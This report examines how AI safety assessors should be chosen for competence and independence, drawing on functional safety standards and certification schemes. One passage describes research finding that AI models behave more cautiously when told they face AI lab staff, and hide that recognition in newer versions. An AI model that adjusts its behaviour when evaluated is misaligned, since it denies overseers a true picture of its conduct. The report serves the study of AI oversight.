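# Competence and independence requirements for people who assess AI safety

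## What AI safety assessors do and why competence and independence both matter

An AI safety assessor is a person or organization that judges the safety of an AI system or of the company that makes it. Some assessors test models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, or for behavior the developer did not intend. Others examine a company's safety policies and check whether its staff follow them. The work resembles financial auditing and consumer product testing, and much of its vocabulary comes from those older fields.

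For most of the field's history, AI developers decided whether to let outsiders check their work. New laws and public commitments narrow that choice. An Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest, but otherwise resembles the laws of California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

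The Illinois law requires assessors to have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise. The accord gives less guidance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. This matters because a company with a December 31 deadline has to choose an assessor, and anyone who later relies on the assessment has to decide whether to trust it.

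### Testing, auditing, certifying and accrediting

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" for any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or its developer, however rigorous or informal. This definition covers several jobs that people often treat as one.

Testing a model means running it on chosen tasks, recording what it does and trying to make it misbehave. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested some recent models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. A test result applies to one version of a model under particular conditions. Developers update their systems often, so a result can go out of date within weeks.

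Auditing a company means comparing its claims and practices with stated criteria and giving an opinion. An auditor may read internal records and interview staff as well as examine models. In one early example, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. They want audits to cover the whole organization because harm can come from a model that the company uses only internally, or from weak security around a model that passed all its tests.

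Certification is a formal statement that a product, person or management system meets a standard. The certifier applies the standard and does not have to decide what counts as safe. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), involves technical testing every quarter. Desai reports that the professional body for American accountants now offers AIUC-1 together with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's internal controls. A certificate is only as useful as its standard, and a customer who has not read the standard may take the certificate for a broader endorsement.

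In accreditation, a body examines a certifier, laboratory or inspection firm and formally states that it is competent and impartial. Desai's firm, Schellman, describes its AI assurance services as accredited in this way. Auditors of frontier developers have no comparable scheme of their own. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating one, with tiers and specialty endorsements. Commenting in June on a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) said the framework relied on things that did not yet exist, including a certified assessor ecosystem.

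*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for an independent external "auditor or evaluator" to judge whether a company's controls work. A company could therefore satisfy this wording by hiring either a team that specializes in attacking models or one that checks paperwork and procedures.

Assessors also differ in their relation to the developer. In a first-party assessment, the developer checks its own work. In a second-party assessment, a customer checks what it is buying, as a hospital might before giving a model access to patient records. A third party is neither the developer nor a customer. The accord asks for both a third-party check and a first-party one, in which an internal team at each company confirms that the controls operate as intended.

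A third-party assessor is not necessarily independent. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have assessed each other's systems as third parties while competing for the same customers. In September 2026, Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models in a similar way, but some people consider this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). A rival has the expertise to assess a system and little reason to hide flaws, but it has reasons to exaggerate them, or to be lenient in the hope of the same treatment in return.

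### Who assesses frontier AI now

Developers' own safety teams have done most of the checking so far. They know the systems best and have the most access to them. But their employer has a release date to meet, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their checks or sign off early.

Outside the companies, the specialists in testing models are mostly small nonprofits, such as METR and Transluce, and government institutes, mainly the British institute and CAISI. In May 2026, CAISI announced voluntary agreements that give it access to several developers' frontier models before release, according to the consultancy EY.

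Accounting, security and consulting firms, such as Schellman, also assess AI systems. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, evaluates them for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for example, how often a model introduces vulnerabilities into software or how much its answers vary. Some assessors work as individuals, such as Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies.

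Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, whereas assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and supporting evidence. Desai argues that both kinds of knowledge are necessary and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. This seems right, and it means that a strong reputation in either field is weaker evidence of competence than it appears.

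Outside evaluators were quite limited in what they could do when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025. Most could only send a model questions and read the answers, as an ordinary user can. They focused on what models can do and, increasingly, on how models tend to behave, and much less on safety culture or company governance. Participation was voluntary, and a few developers accounted for most of it.

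Some companies have since offered more. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access at Anthropic comparable to that of its own risk teams and a right to publish what they find. Yet no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

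### A simple model of how a flaw comes to light

Why insist on both competence and independence? A little arithmetic helps. Suppose that a developer's system has one dangerous flaw and that an assessor comes to look. The assessor has to be able to see the relevant evidence, then recognize the flaw in it, and then report the flaw without burying or softening it. The chance that all of this happens is a product:

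P(flaw reported) = P(evidence seen) × P(flaw found, given the evidence) × P(flaw reported, once found)

An assessor's access determines how likely they are to see the evidence. Competence mostly affects how likely they are to find the flaw, and independence mostly affects how likely they are to report it. The numbers below are invented to show how these factors combine, and do not estimate any real assessor's performance.

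| Invented case | Sees evidence | Finds flaw | Reports it | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Perfect candor | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Complete access | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Greater skill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.58 |

None of the three starting chances looks alarming, but the flaw still goes unreported almost two times in three. Making the assessor perfectly candid raises the overall chance of the flaw being reported only to 0.40, because candor was already high. Raising the chance of finding the flaw from 0.5 to 0.8 instead brings the overall chance to 0.58.

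The weakest factor offers the most room for improvement, and that is not always skill, because raising any one factor from x to 1 multiplies the result by 1/x. Suppose an assessor fears losing the client and reports only three in ten of the serious flaws found. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12. The same gain in skill, from 0.5 to 0.8, raises it to only 0.19, while perfect candor raises it to 0.40. If any factor is zero, the overall chance is zero, so even a highly skilled and candid assessor will report no flaws without seeing the evidence.

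The model leaves out false alarms, which waste time and damage credibility, and the work of fixing a flaw after it is reported. It also treats seeing, finding and reporting as separate steps, though in practice an assessor may need to find a first hint before knowing what further evidence to ask for. Still, readers can use it to ask what any proposed rule about assessors would change.

### How real assessments lose flaws

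Developers largely decide what outsiders may see, but assessors can miss evidence even when developers don't refuse access. Sometimes the rules direct assessors to look in the wrong place. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Assessors can also receive too much material. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and that auditors first need access to people.

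AI assessors also face a difficulty that accountants do not, because the model they examine may react to who they are. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the models were told they were dealing with. The effects were small on average, but with employees of AI labs, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer models no longer show this sign. If models adjust to assessors in a similar way, even complete access to a model will not guarantee that assessors see how it behaves with everyone else.

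Flaws in an AI system are hard to find even with access to the evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to provoke harmful behavior, depend on the testers' skill, so a weak team's failure to find problems is little evidence that the model is safe. Chiodo argues that an audit team should include every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. Few organizations outside the labs could meet that standard today.

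Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from what its evaluators publish, but could not remove a finding merely for being unfavorable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any such right undermines independent reporting from the start. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Some redaction is hard to avoid, since a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help people misuse the model. The chance that a finding is reported depends on who decides that a passage is too sensitive, and whether the assessor can tell readers that something is missing.

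### Why the factors pull on one another

A regulator usually can't improve one factor in the multiplication without affecting the others. Placing evaluators inside a company should help them see more, but they would also work and socialize with its staff, and Chiodo warns that it becomes difficult to criticize people who are almost friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both are predicting what would happen, without results from such a scheme, but the mechanism is familiar enough to take seriously.

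Rules that protect independence can also exclude competent assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit work, in either direction. This would remove the temptation to favor a past or future employer, but it would also temporarily exclude the people with the most recent knowledge of how frontier systems work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that lab employees are well suited to evaluate models. The companies have an interest in saying so, but a strict ban on past ties would clearly shrink the pool of assessors.

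In this invented example, small side effects are enough to make a strict rule backfire. If the rule makes the assessor perfectly candid but lowers the chance of finding the flaw from 0.5 to 0.45, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.45 × 1.0 = 0.36, the same as before. If the developer also becomes warier of opening its files to strangers, and the chance of seeing the evidence drops from 0.8 to 0.7, the overall chance falls to about 0.32. Had candor started at 0.3, the same rule would have raised the overall chance from 0.12 to about 0.32, even with the reduced access.

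Competence and independence can also reinforce each other. An outsider may spot a problem that a close-knit internal team has persuaded itself isn't there, so independence can improve the chance of finding a flaw as well as of reporting it. Competence can support candor, because an evaluator who understands the evidence thoroughly is much better placed to stand by a finding when a developer disputes it or pushes to narrow it.

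One way to ease the trade-off is to combine assessors rather than look for one with every virtue. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organizations subcontract or form consortia to cover the skills they lack. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to embed several evaluation organizations, each with deep expertise in its area, and to let them say publicly where they disagree. In the invented example, adding a second assessor with the same skill and candor, who examines the same evidence separately, raises the chance that at least one of them reports the flaw from 0.36 to about 0.56. Adding more assessors cannot raise it above 0.8, because in the remaining cases the files and systems the developer shows them do not contain the evidence.

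## How functional safety standards grade an assessor's independence

Chemical plants, railways and car makers had to decide how independent an assessor should be from the developer long before AI companies did. They rely on automatic systems to prevent accidents, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a reactor climbs too high, and someone has to judge whether those systems will work when needed. Their standards require more independence where a failure would do more harm. A colleague may assess a minor safety function, but the assessor must come from a separate organization if a failure could kill many people. These rules mainly make an assessor who finds a flaw more likely to report it.

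IEC 61508 is the broadest of these standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998, and the current edition is *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Many industries have based their own standards on it, including IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for cars.

### Safety integrity levels

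A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliable a safety function must be. It applies to a single function, such as "close the valve at high pressure", not to a whole plant. Engineers choose it after a risk analysis, based on how much of the risk the function must remove. For functions that a plant needs less than once a year, SIL 1 allows a chance of failure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 each time the function is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the example of a function with a permitted failure probability of 0.005, or once in 200 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, though railway signaling relies on it.

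Engineers can calculate how often hardware will wear out or break at random, but the IEC acknowledges that the probability of mistakes in the specification or the software generally cannot be quantified. A higher SIL therefore also brings stricter demands on how people design, document and check the system. Someone has to judge whether the engineers met those demands, because this cannot be calculated.

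### What a functional safety assessment covers

Clause 8 of the standard's first part contains the rules for this judgment. The IEC's 1997 draft of the first edition requires the company to appoint one or more people to judge the functional safety the system has achieved. These assessors must have access to everyone involved in the safety work and to all relevant information and equipment, and few outside evaluators of AI models have comparable access.

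The assessment covers every phase of a system's life, from concept to decommissioning. A company may assess several phases together, but an assessment must take place before the hazards are present, which for a chemical plant means before start-up. Assessors also examine design tools, such as compilers, and check whether the company acted on earlier recommendations. They then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

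The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a British industry guide, distinguishes a functional safety assessment from a functional safety audit, which checks whether staff follow the planned procedures. Assessors use audit results as evidence, but an audit alone does not determine whether the system is safe enough.

Assessments are smaller in practice than the clause might suggest. According to Lundteigen, one or two people typically prepare for a few days and then spend a day or two on site, where they spot-check the main documents and question staff. This means that even a fully independent assessor examines only a sample of the evidence.

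The company must also have a plan for each assessment that states its scope, who will do it, and how independent and competent they are. In the IEC's draft, the assessors and the managers responsible for the safety work must approve this plan beforehand. That avoids later arguments about what the assessors may look at, but it also gives the people being assessed a say in the scope.

### Persons, departments and organizations

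In the part of the draft that defines terms, the IEC (1997) distinguishes three degrees of separation:

- An independent person takes no part in the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them.
- An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities.
- An independent organization is separate from the responsible organizations "by management and other resources".

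These definitions apply to one phase of the work at a time, so an engineer who wrote the hazard analysis could count as independent when assessing the software, even though that engineer is badly placed to notice a hazard the analysis missed. The definitions cover only the assessor's organizational position and don't mention fees, shareholdings, past jobs or friendships.

In *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), the ISA Working Group, a group of British practitioners, judges independence by whether anything might impair an assessor's impartiality or call it into question. The group is particularly wary of assessors giving advice, because an assessor who tells a project team how to close a gap in its evidence then has an interest in that advice succeeding. It recommends that teams get in-depth advice from separate consultants.

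The 61508 Association describes assessment as a collaborative effort and suggests that, if a team becomes defensive, the assessor may need to be less critical and more understanding. This might well help the assessor get documents from a reluctant team. But an assessor who tones down criticism to avoid conflict loses part of the benefit of being separate from the team, and could still satisfy every definition in the standard.

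### The minimum for each level

Two tables in clause 8 set the minimum level of independence for assessors. One grades it by SIL and applies to specifying, designing and building the safety system. The other grades it by the consequences of a failure and applies to the rest of the system's life, including the hazard analysis, installation, operation and later changes. One practical reason for having both is that engineers don't know the SIL until they have analyzed the hazards, so the independence needed to assess that analysis has to be graded another way.

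The table for SILs works as follows. "Familiar" and "unfamiliar" are shorthand for a judgment that the standard describes at more length.

| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Minimum | Minimum if the design is familiar | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Independent department | Optional | Minimum if the design is unfamiliar | Minimum if the design is familiar | Insufficient |
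| Independent organization | Optional | Optional | Minimum if the design is unfamiliar | Minimum |

The table for consequences has the same pattern, with four categories in place of the SILs. The IEC's typical examples are a minor injury, a serious permanent injury or a single death, several deaths, and very many deaths. Each industry has to define the categories for itself.

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, two cells are possible and only one of them applies. Four factors push towards the stricter one:

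- little experience with similar designs
- greater complexity
- a more novel design
- more novel technology

The 1997 draft also lists a lack of standardized design features. A frontier AI model would do badly on most of these counts.

The minimum independence required of an assessor depends on the SIL and on whether the design is familiar. SIL 1 requires an independent person and SIL 4 an independent organization, whether or not the design is familiar. At SIL 2, a familiar design requires an independent person and an unfamiliar one an independent department. At SIL 3, a familiar design requires an independent department and an unfamiliar one an independent organization. An unfamiliar design at SIL 2 therefore raises the requirement by as much as moving to SIL 3, where the reliability target is ten times stricter.

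The factors have no scores or thresholds. Where no industry standard settles the choice, the company should explain in writing why it chose one cell over the other. The weakness is that the same company decides whether its design is novel and would have to find, and perhaps pay for, a more independent assessor.

Companies sometimes read the either/or cells too loosely. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page for customers of the industrial control system maker Yokogawa, says that an independent person can assess a SIL 2 function but that a department is preferable. The IEC's rule is stricter. Once the factors point to a department, the draft labels an independent person "not recommended", the same label it gives an independent person at SIL 4.

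The draft called the minimum level of independence "highly recommended" and let a company go below it if the company recorded why. The 2010 edition uses firmer labels, which Yokogawa's reproduction of the table gives as "minimum required" and "insufficient". The equipment maker ABB also says the newer edition strengthened the mandatory requirements for assessments.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a chemical company needs a function that cuts off the feed to a reactor when the pressure gets too high. Its risk analysis permits one failure in 200 demands, which corresponds to SIL 2. Because the company's engineers have built a dozen such functions with the same sensors and controller, and the logic is simple, an independent person is enough for the assessment. This can be an engineer from the same department who didn't work on the design and isn't responsible for it.

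The company then decides to detect the dangerous state with a new kind of sensor and with software that none of its staff have used before. The reliability target is the same, but most of the factors now point to the stricter cell, so the assessor should come from another department, and the colleague who could have assessed the familiar version no longer qualifies.

The plant also has a tank of toxic gas, and a second function has to seal it off if a pipe leaks. The risk analysis permits only one failure in 2,500 demands, a probability of 0.0004, which is SIL 3. A colleague from the design department cannot assess this function, however familiar the design is. A separate department may assess it if the company has built many such functions, but an independent organization must do so if the design is new to the company.

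The company then runs both functions on one controller to save money. The standard bases the minimum level of independence on a system's most demanding function, so the SIL 3 requirement also applies to the pressure function. If a gas release could kill very many people in a nearby town, the table for consequences requires an independent organization to assess the hazard analysis, even where an independent department may assess the controller.

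Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) says companies often notice such jumps too late, when the assessors may already work inside the project team and changing the reporting lines causes delay and rework. Intertek has a commercial interest in this warning, because it sells assessments and offers to act as the independent organization "for SIL 3 and above". The table allows an internal department to assess at SIL 3 when the design is familiar.

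### Cars: four grades, all possible in-house

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is the baseline for production cars (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

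ISO (2018) then gives each type of check a grade of independence:

- I0: the check should happen, and if it does, someone other than the author of the work must do it.
- I1: the check must happen, and someone other than the author must do it.
- I2: the check must happen, and the person doing it must be outside the author's team and report to a different direct superior.
- I3: the check must happen, and the person doing it must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority, meaning the power to approve the product for production.

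The grades therefore determine both whether a check is compulsory and who may carry it out. A selection from the standard's table shows how the grades rise. A dash means the standard has no requirement.

| Check | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the safety plan | — | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Review of the integration and test strategy | — | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
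| Functional safety assessment | — | — | I0 | I2 | I3 |

The hazard analysis must be reviewed with the strictest grade of independence at every level, even for functions that turn out to need no ASIL. The reviewer judges, among other things, whether the engineers chose the right ASILs. A rating that is too low would weaken every later check and lower the independence of the people carrying it out, so a strict rule is sensible. IEC 61508 is more lenient because it allows less independence when the consequences are mild.

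Unlike the IEC standard, the car standard never requires a separate organization, so a company can satisfy all four grades with its own employees. But I3 explicitly covers release authority, which the IEC's definitions leave out. This matters because an assessor who answers to the manager responsible for launching the car on time is under pressure even if the two work in different departments.

ISO also lets the assessor decide how broadly and deeply to look and what information to request. Assistants may be less independent than the assessor, down to I1, as long as the assessor appraises what they contribute. This eases the conflict between independence and expertise, because someone who knows the system well can help without making the final judgment.

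### Aircraft software: independence objective by objective

DO-178C, which the aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011, requires independence throughout the engineering work rather than only at a final assessment. It assigns software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. Each level except E has a list of objectives, some of which the developer has to meet "with independence".

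| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

At levels C and D, the objectives that require independence all concern quality assurance, such as confirming that the team followed its own plans. Level B adds technical checks, for example that the source code matches the detailed requirements and that the tests exercised every statement in the code. Level A requires independence for more technical checks and adds a stricter measure of test coverage.

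Under DO-178C, a technical check is independent if the item is verified by someone other than its developer, or by a tool that does an equivalent job. The verifier can be a close colleague of the developer. Quality assurance staff must also have the authority to ensure that the team corrects the problems they find. Aviation regulators decide separately whether to approve the aircraft, so DO-178C does not have to provide all of the independence itself.

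*Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) gives some idea of how the aviation approach differs from the one for cars by comparing ISO 26262 with DO-254, the related standard for aircraft electronics. The two have about equally strict requirements for independent checks of the process, but ISO 26262 doesn't require independence when verifying the hardware itself. The paper counts this among the reasons the car standard gives less assurance in hardware verification. The aviation standards put more weight on an early check by a slightly independent person than on a late assessment by a very independent one, and the two catch different mistakes.

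### IEEE 1012: separating people, management and money

IEEE 1012 is a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for verification and validation, the work of checking that a system meets its requirements and serves its purpose. It divides independence into three parts:

- Technical independence means that the verifiers did not help to develop the system and form their own understanding of the problem. Where possible they also use their own tools.
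- Managerial independence means that they belong to an organization separate from the developers and the program's managers. They choose what to examine and can report findings without anyone's prior approval.
- Financial independence means that the developer does not control their budget, and so cannot end an awkward inquiry by moving the money elsewhere.

An annex describes several ways to combine these parts. The "classical" arrangement has all three in full, and the annex associates it with the highest of four integrity levels. In a "modified" arrangement, the verifiers report to the lead contractor, which reduces their managerial independence, but they keep a separate budget. In an "internal" arrangement, the developer uses its own staff, and all three parts are weaker.

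The same person can be independent enough for one of these standards but not for another. A reviewer from a separate department whose hours are paid from the project manager's budget may verify level A aircraft software and assess a familiar SIL 3 system. But the arrangement lacks financial independence under IEEE 1012 and would probably fall short of I3 for a car, because I3 includes independence of resources. Calling an assessor "independent" is therefore not very informative without saying from whom and in what respect.

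### When a company's own unit counts as an independent organization

Even at SIL 4, a company may be able to use its own people instead of hiring an outside firm, according to a note in the IEC's draft, if it has an internal organization that is skilled in risk assessment and separate, in management and other resources, from those responsible for the main development. The IEC repeated this in a 2005 answer about whether high independence requires third-party certification. The answer appears in *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence...* (2025), a support page from Omron, which makes automation equipment.

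The case for allowing internal assessors is that separation is meant to protect assessors from pressure, and ownership is a poor guide to how much pressure they face. A large manufacturer may have a safety division with its own director and budget, whose staff have never met the project team, while a small consultancy may get half its income from the client it is assessing. NASA has a center in West Virginia that checks the software of missions run by other parts of the agency, and few people would call those checks a formality. Internal assessors may also know the technology better, and they can see confidential designs without lengthy negotiation.

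The same note can have the opposite effect on small companies. If everyone there has worked on the product, the company may need an outside assessor even when the standard requires only an independent person. The rule therefore depends on whether the assessor is actually separate from the work, and does not simply favor companies that want to keep assessments in-house.

However, an internal unit and the project it assesses share a boss at some level, even if only the chief executive. The unit's staff may also hold shares in the company or hope for promotion elsewhere in it. The IEC has used stricter wording for explosion protection. The 2020 entry for *independent verifier* in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, requires separation by management and other resources, "including financial", and from sales as well as from design and manufacture. The entry's examples are second- and third-party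 assessors, test laboratories and certifying bodies, and do not include a manufacturer's own unit.

Similar doubts arise when the supplier of a safety system offers to assess it. Yokogawa advertises independent assessments of safety systems "regardless of the make and type", which presumably includes systems that Yokogawa made. Whether such an assessment would meet the standard depends on how Yokogawa separates its assessors from the people who design and sell its equipment, and a customer can't learn that from the advertisement.

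The allowance is reasonable where the internal unit controls its own budget, does not answer to whoever decides on release, and can show both to a customer or regulator. The IEC's note covers management and resources but does not require anyone outside the company to confirm the separation, so a company can meet the strictest grade in the table largely on its own description of how it is organized.

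## How functional safety assessors prove their competence

An assessor from a separate organization may still know too little to find most flaws, so IEC 61508 also has requirements for competence. It has tables that set how independent an assessor must be, for example at SIL 3, but no such table for competence, so a company has to judge for itself whether an assessor knows enough. Since the late 1990s, British institutions and several certification companies have tried to make this judgment easier to check.

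### What the standard requires

In an annex to its 1997 draft, the IEC lists what a company should consider when deciding whether someone is fit for a safety duty. Four of the factors are kinds of knowledge:

- engineering in the area of application, such as chemical reactors
- the technology, such as electronics or software
- safety engineering for that technology
- the law and safety regulations

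The company should also check that the person's qualifications and experience are relevant to the specific duties. The check should be more rigorous if a failure would do more harm, if the safety integrity level (SIL) is higher, or if the design, design procedures or application is new. The more competence the job demands, the more closely the person's experience should match it.

Harm, SIL and novelty also raise the required independence, so a company with a novel, high-SIL design has to find someone who is both more separate from the project and better informed about it. Few people have worked on anything similar, and the annex contains no advice on what to do if no suitable assessor exists.

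The annex was only advisory. According to Process Engineering's *Briefing*, the first edition made competence compulsory only for functional safety assessment, and the 2010 edition extended the requirement to everyone with a defined safety activity. So for about 12 years, the rule was stricter for assessors than for the engineers whose work they assessed.

Generowicz (2013) points out in *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment* that the 2010 edition also requires companies to keep assessing people's competence, but does not specify how to define or measure it. The second edition of IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, is somewhat more specific. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511*, the standard requires a procedure for managing competence, with documented assessments at regular intervals and whenever someone new takes over a role.

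### The British competence criteria

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) published competence criteria for safety practitioners in 1999, together with the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and the British Computer Society. The criteria divide safety work into 12 units, such as hazard analysis, software and independent safety assessment. Each unit consists of tasks and personal attributes, with a description of the evidence a person needs at each of three levels:

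- A supervised practitioner knows enough about good practice to work under someone who checks the results.
- A practitioner has enough demonstrated experience to work without detailed supervision.
- An expert understands why people do things in certain ways, knows how past systems have failed, and can work in novel situations.

Generowicz gives the example of defining a project's scope. A supervised practitioner has to identify the information needed and describe how people obtain it. A practitioner has to show how people collected it on real projects, using design documents, notes or minutes. The criterion for an expert is the same here, so even these detailed criteria leave the line between the top two levels to judgment.

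The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) builds on the IET's unit for assessors, which has 15 elements. The group classes nine of them as technical, including planning an assessment, auditing, and judging other people's safety analyses. The other six are behavioral, such as forming a judgment, drawing information out of people, and personal integrity. Assessors don't necessarily need to be able to perform every task they assess, but they should be able to recognize when someone is compromising their independence and know how to respond. The group therefore treats resistance to pressure partly as a skill.

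The group also notes that customers do not usually specify behavioral competence when they hire an assessor. Yet behavioral qualities most affect whether an assessor reports an unwelcome finding.

Team members can supply the necessary competence between them. The team leader usually needs a higher level of competence, plus either a set number of years as an assessor in the industry or a qualification such as Chartered Engineer. The group wants the assessment plan to include a written justification of the team's competence. It also expects customers to be competent enough to judge the evidence, or to hire an adviser who is.

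The 61508 Association considers the IET's unit appropriate for assessors and expects whoever is accountable for an assessment to be at expert level. It reasons that the most serious failures to comply tend to be in areas the project team has not addressed at all. An assessor with a checklist can confirm that the hazard analysis exists and is signed, but noticing a hazard that nobody wrote down requires broad knowledge of similar systems. People working outside their experience often don't know what they are missing.

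HSE's *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007) advises companies on applying such criteria. The advice is voluntary, but a company that follows it will normally be doing enough to comply with British law. The company compares each person with the criteria for a role, then records the result, any need for supervision and an expiry date. In one example, an experienced software designer offers a specification for a car plant as evidence of competence to work on emergency shutdown systems in the chemical industry. The person judging the evidence credits the design skills but records that the designer has no specific expertise in shutdown systems.

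HSE expects competence to fade. Someone who has done a job well for years can slip into bad habits or fall behind the technology without noticing, so companies should monitor people and reassess them before their assessment expires. Companies should apply the same rules, including a check for conflicts of interest, to whoever judges competence.

Proving competence takes a lot of work. According to The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines*, many people found the IET's detailed 2015 code of practice daunting, and the IET followed it with a simpler framework in 2022. Detailed criteria are easier to check, but they are of little use if a company finds them too hard to apply and gives up.

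### Certifying a person

A personal certificate saves a customer some of this work. The American consultancy exida administers the Certified Functional Safety Expert (CFSE) and the lower-level Certified Functional Safety Professional (CFSP) certificates. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, offers FS Engineer and FS Expert certificates. Risknowlogy's *FS Expert™️ certification, a 5-step process … for experts* describes a third program, which relies on evidence of past work.

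| Certificate | Experience | Exam | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| exida CFSP | 2 years, which can include study | 4 hours | References |
| exida CFSE | 10 years, or 7 with a bachelor's degree in engineering | 6 hours | References |
| TÜV Rheinland FS Engineer | 3 years in functional safety | At the end of a course | Engineering degree, full attendance |
| TÜV Rheinland FS Expert | 10 years in functional safety | None | Career documents, interview |
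| Risknowlogy Expert | 1,500 hours on functional safety projects | None listed | Formal training, two case studies, two references, interview |

The title "expert" can therefore mean quite different things. At 40 hours a week, 1,500 hours is about nine months of work. That is not fully comparable with ten years, because Risknowlogy counts only hours on functional safety projects, while an engineer may spend much of a ten-year career on other things. Neither number shows what the person did in that time or how well they did it.

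exida allows published standards in its exams and requires 80% to pass. For the CFSE, half the points come from multiple-choice questions and half from short answers and a case study, each with its own minimum score. The minimum for multiple choice hardly matters, because a candidate who gets only 30 of those 50 points needs full marks on everything else.

In both exams, candidates can choose which written questions to answer. exida says this lets CFSP candidates avoid an area they know less well. This is reasonable for an engineer who will specialize, but less so for an assessor, who may have to notice a problem in the area they skipped.

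Two graders mark each exam without knowing the candidate's name, and a third looks at it if only one of them passes the candidate. Trainers cannot grade. The second grader sees the first grader's comments, so the two marks are not fully independent.

TÜV Rheinland leaves the teaching to outside course providers, who write their own material and exams for TÜV Rheinland to review. According to Generowicz, this is because TÜV Rheinland accepts that many questions about the standards have no single correct answer and wants students to debate them in a classroom, while exida tests everyone against one interpretation. Course providers can also have some discretion over who qualifies. Rockwell Automation, which teaches one of the courses, accepts a manager's letter certifying engineer-level responsibilities in place of a degree, and sets the pass mark at 70%.

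exida criticizes programs in which people take a course and then an exam on the same material, and compares them to calling someone an expert mechanic after a week's training. It competes with such programs, but the regulator has a similar concern. HSE advises employers to ask whether an exam took place straight after training, in which case it may show only what the person could remember for a few days.

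Organizations that issue certificates often claim less for them than an employer might assume. TÜV Rheinland's *FS Engineer* states that the certificate confirms attendance, a passed exam and specified knowledge of one topic. According to Generowicz, the International Society of Automation emphasizes that its certificates recognize education and do not indicate competence.

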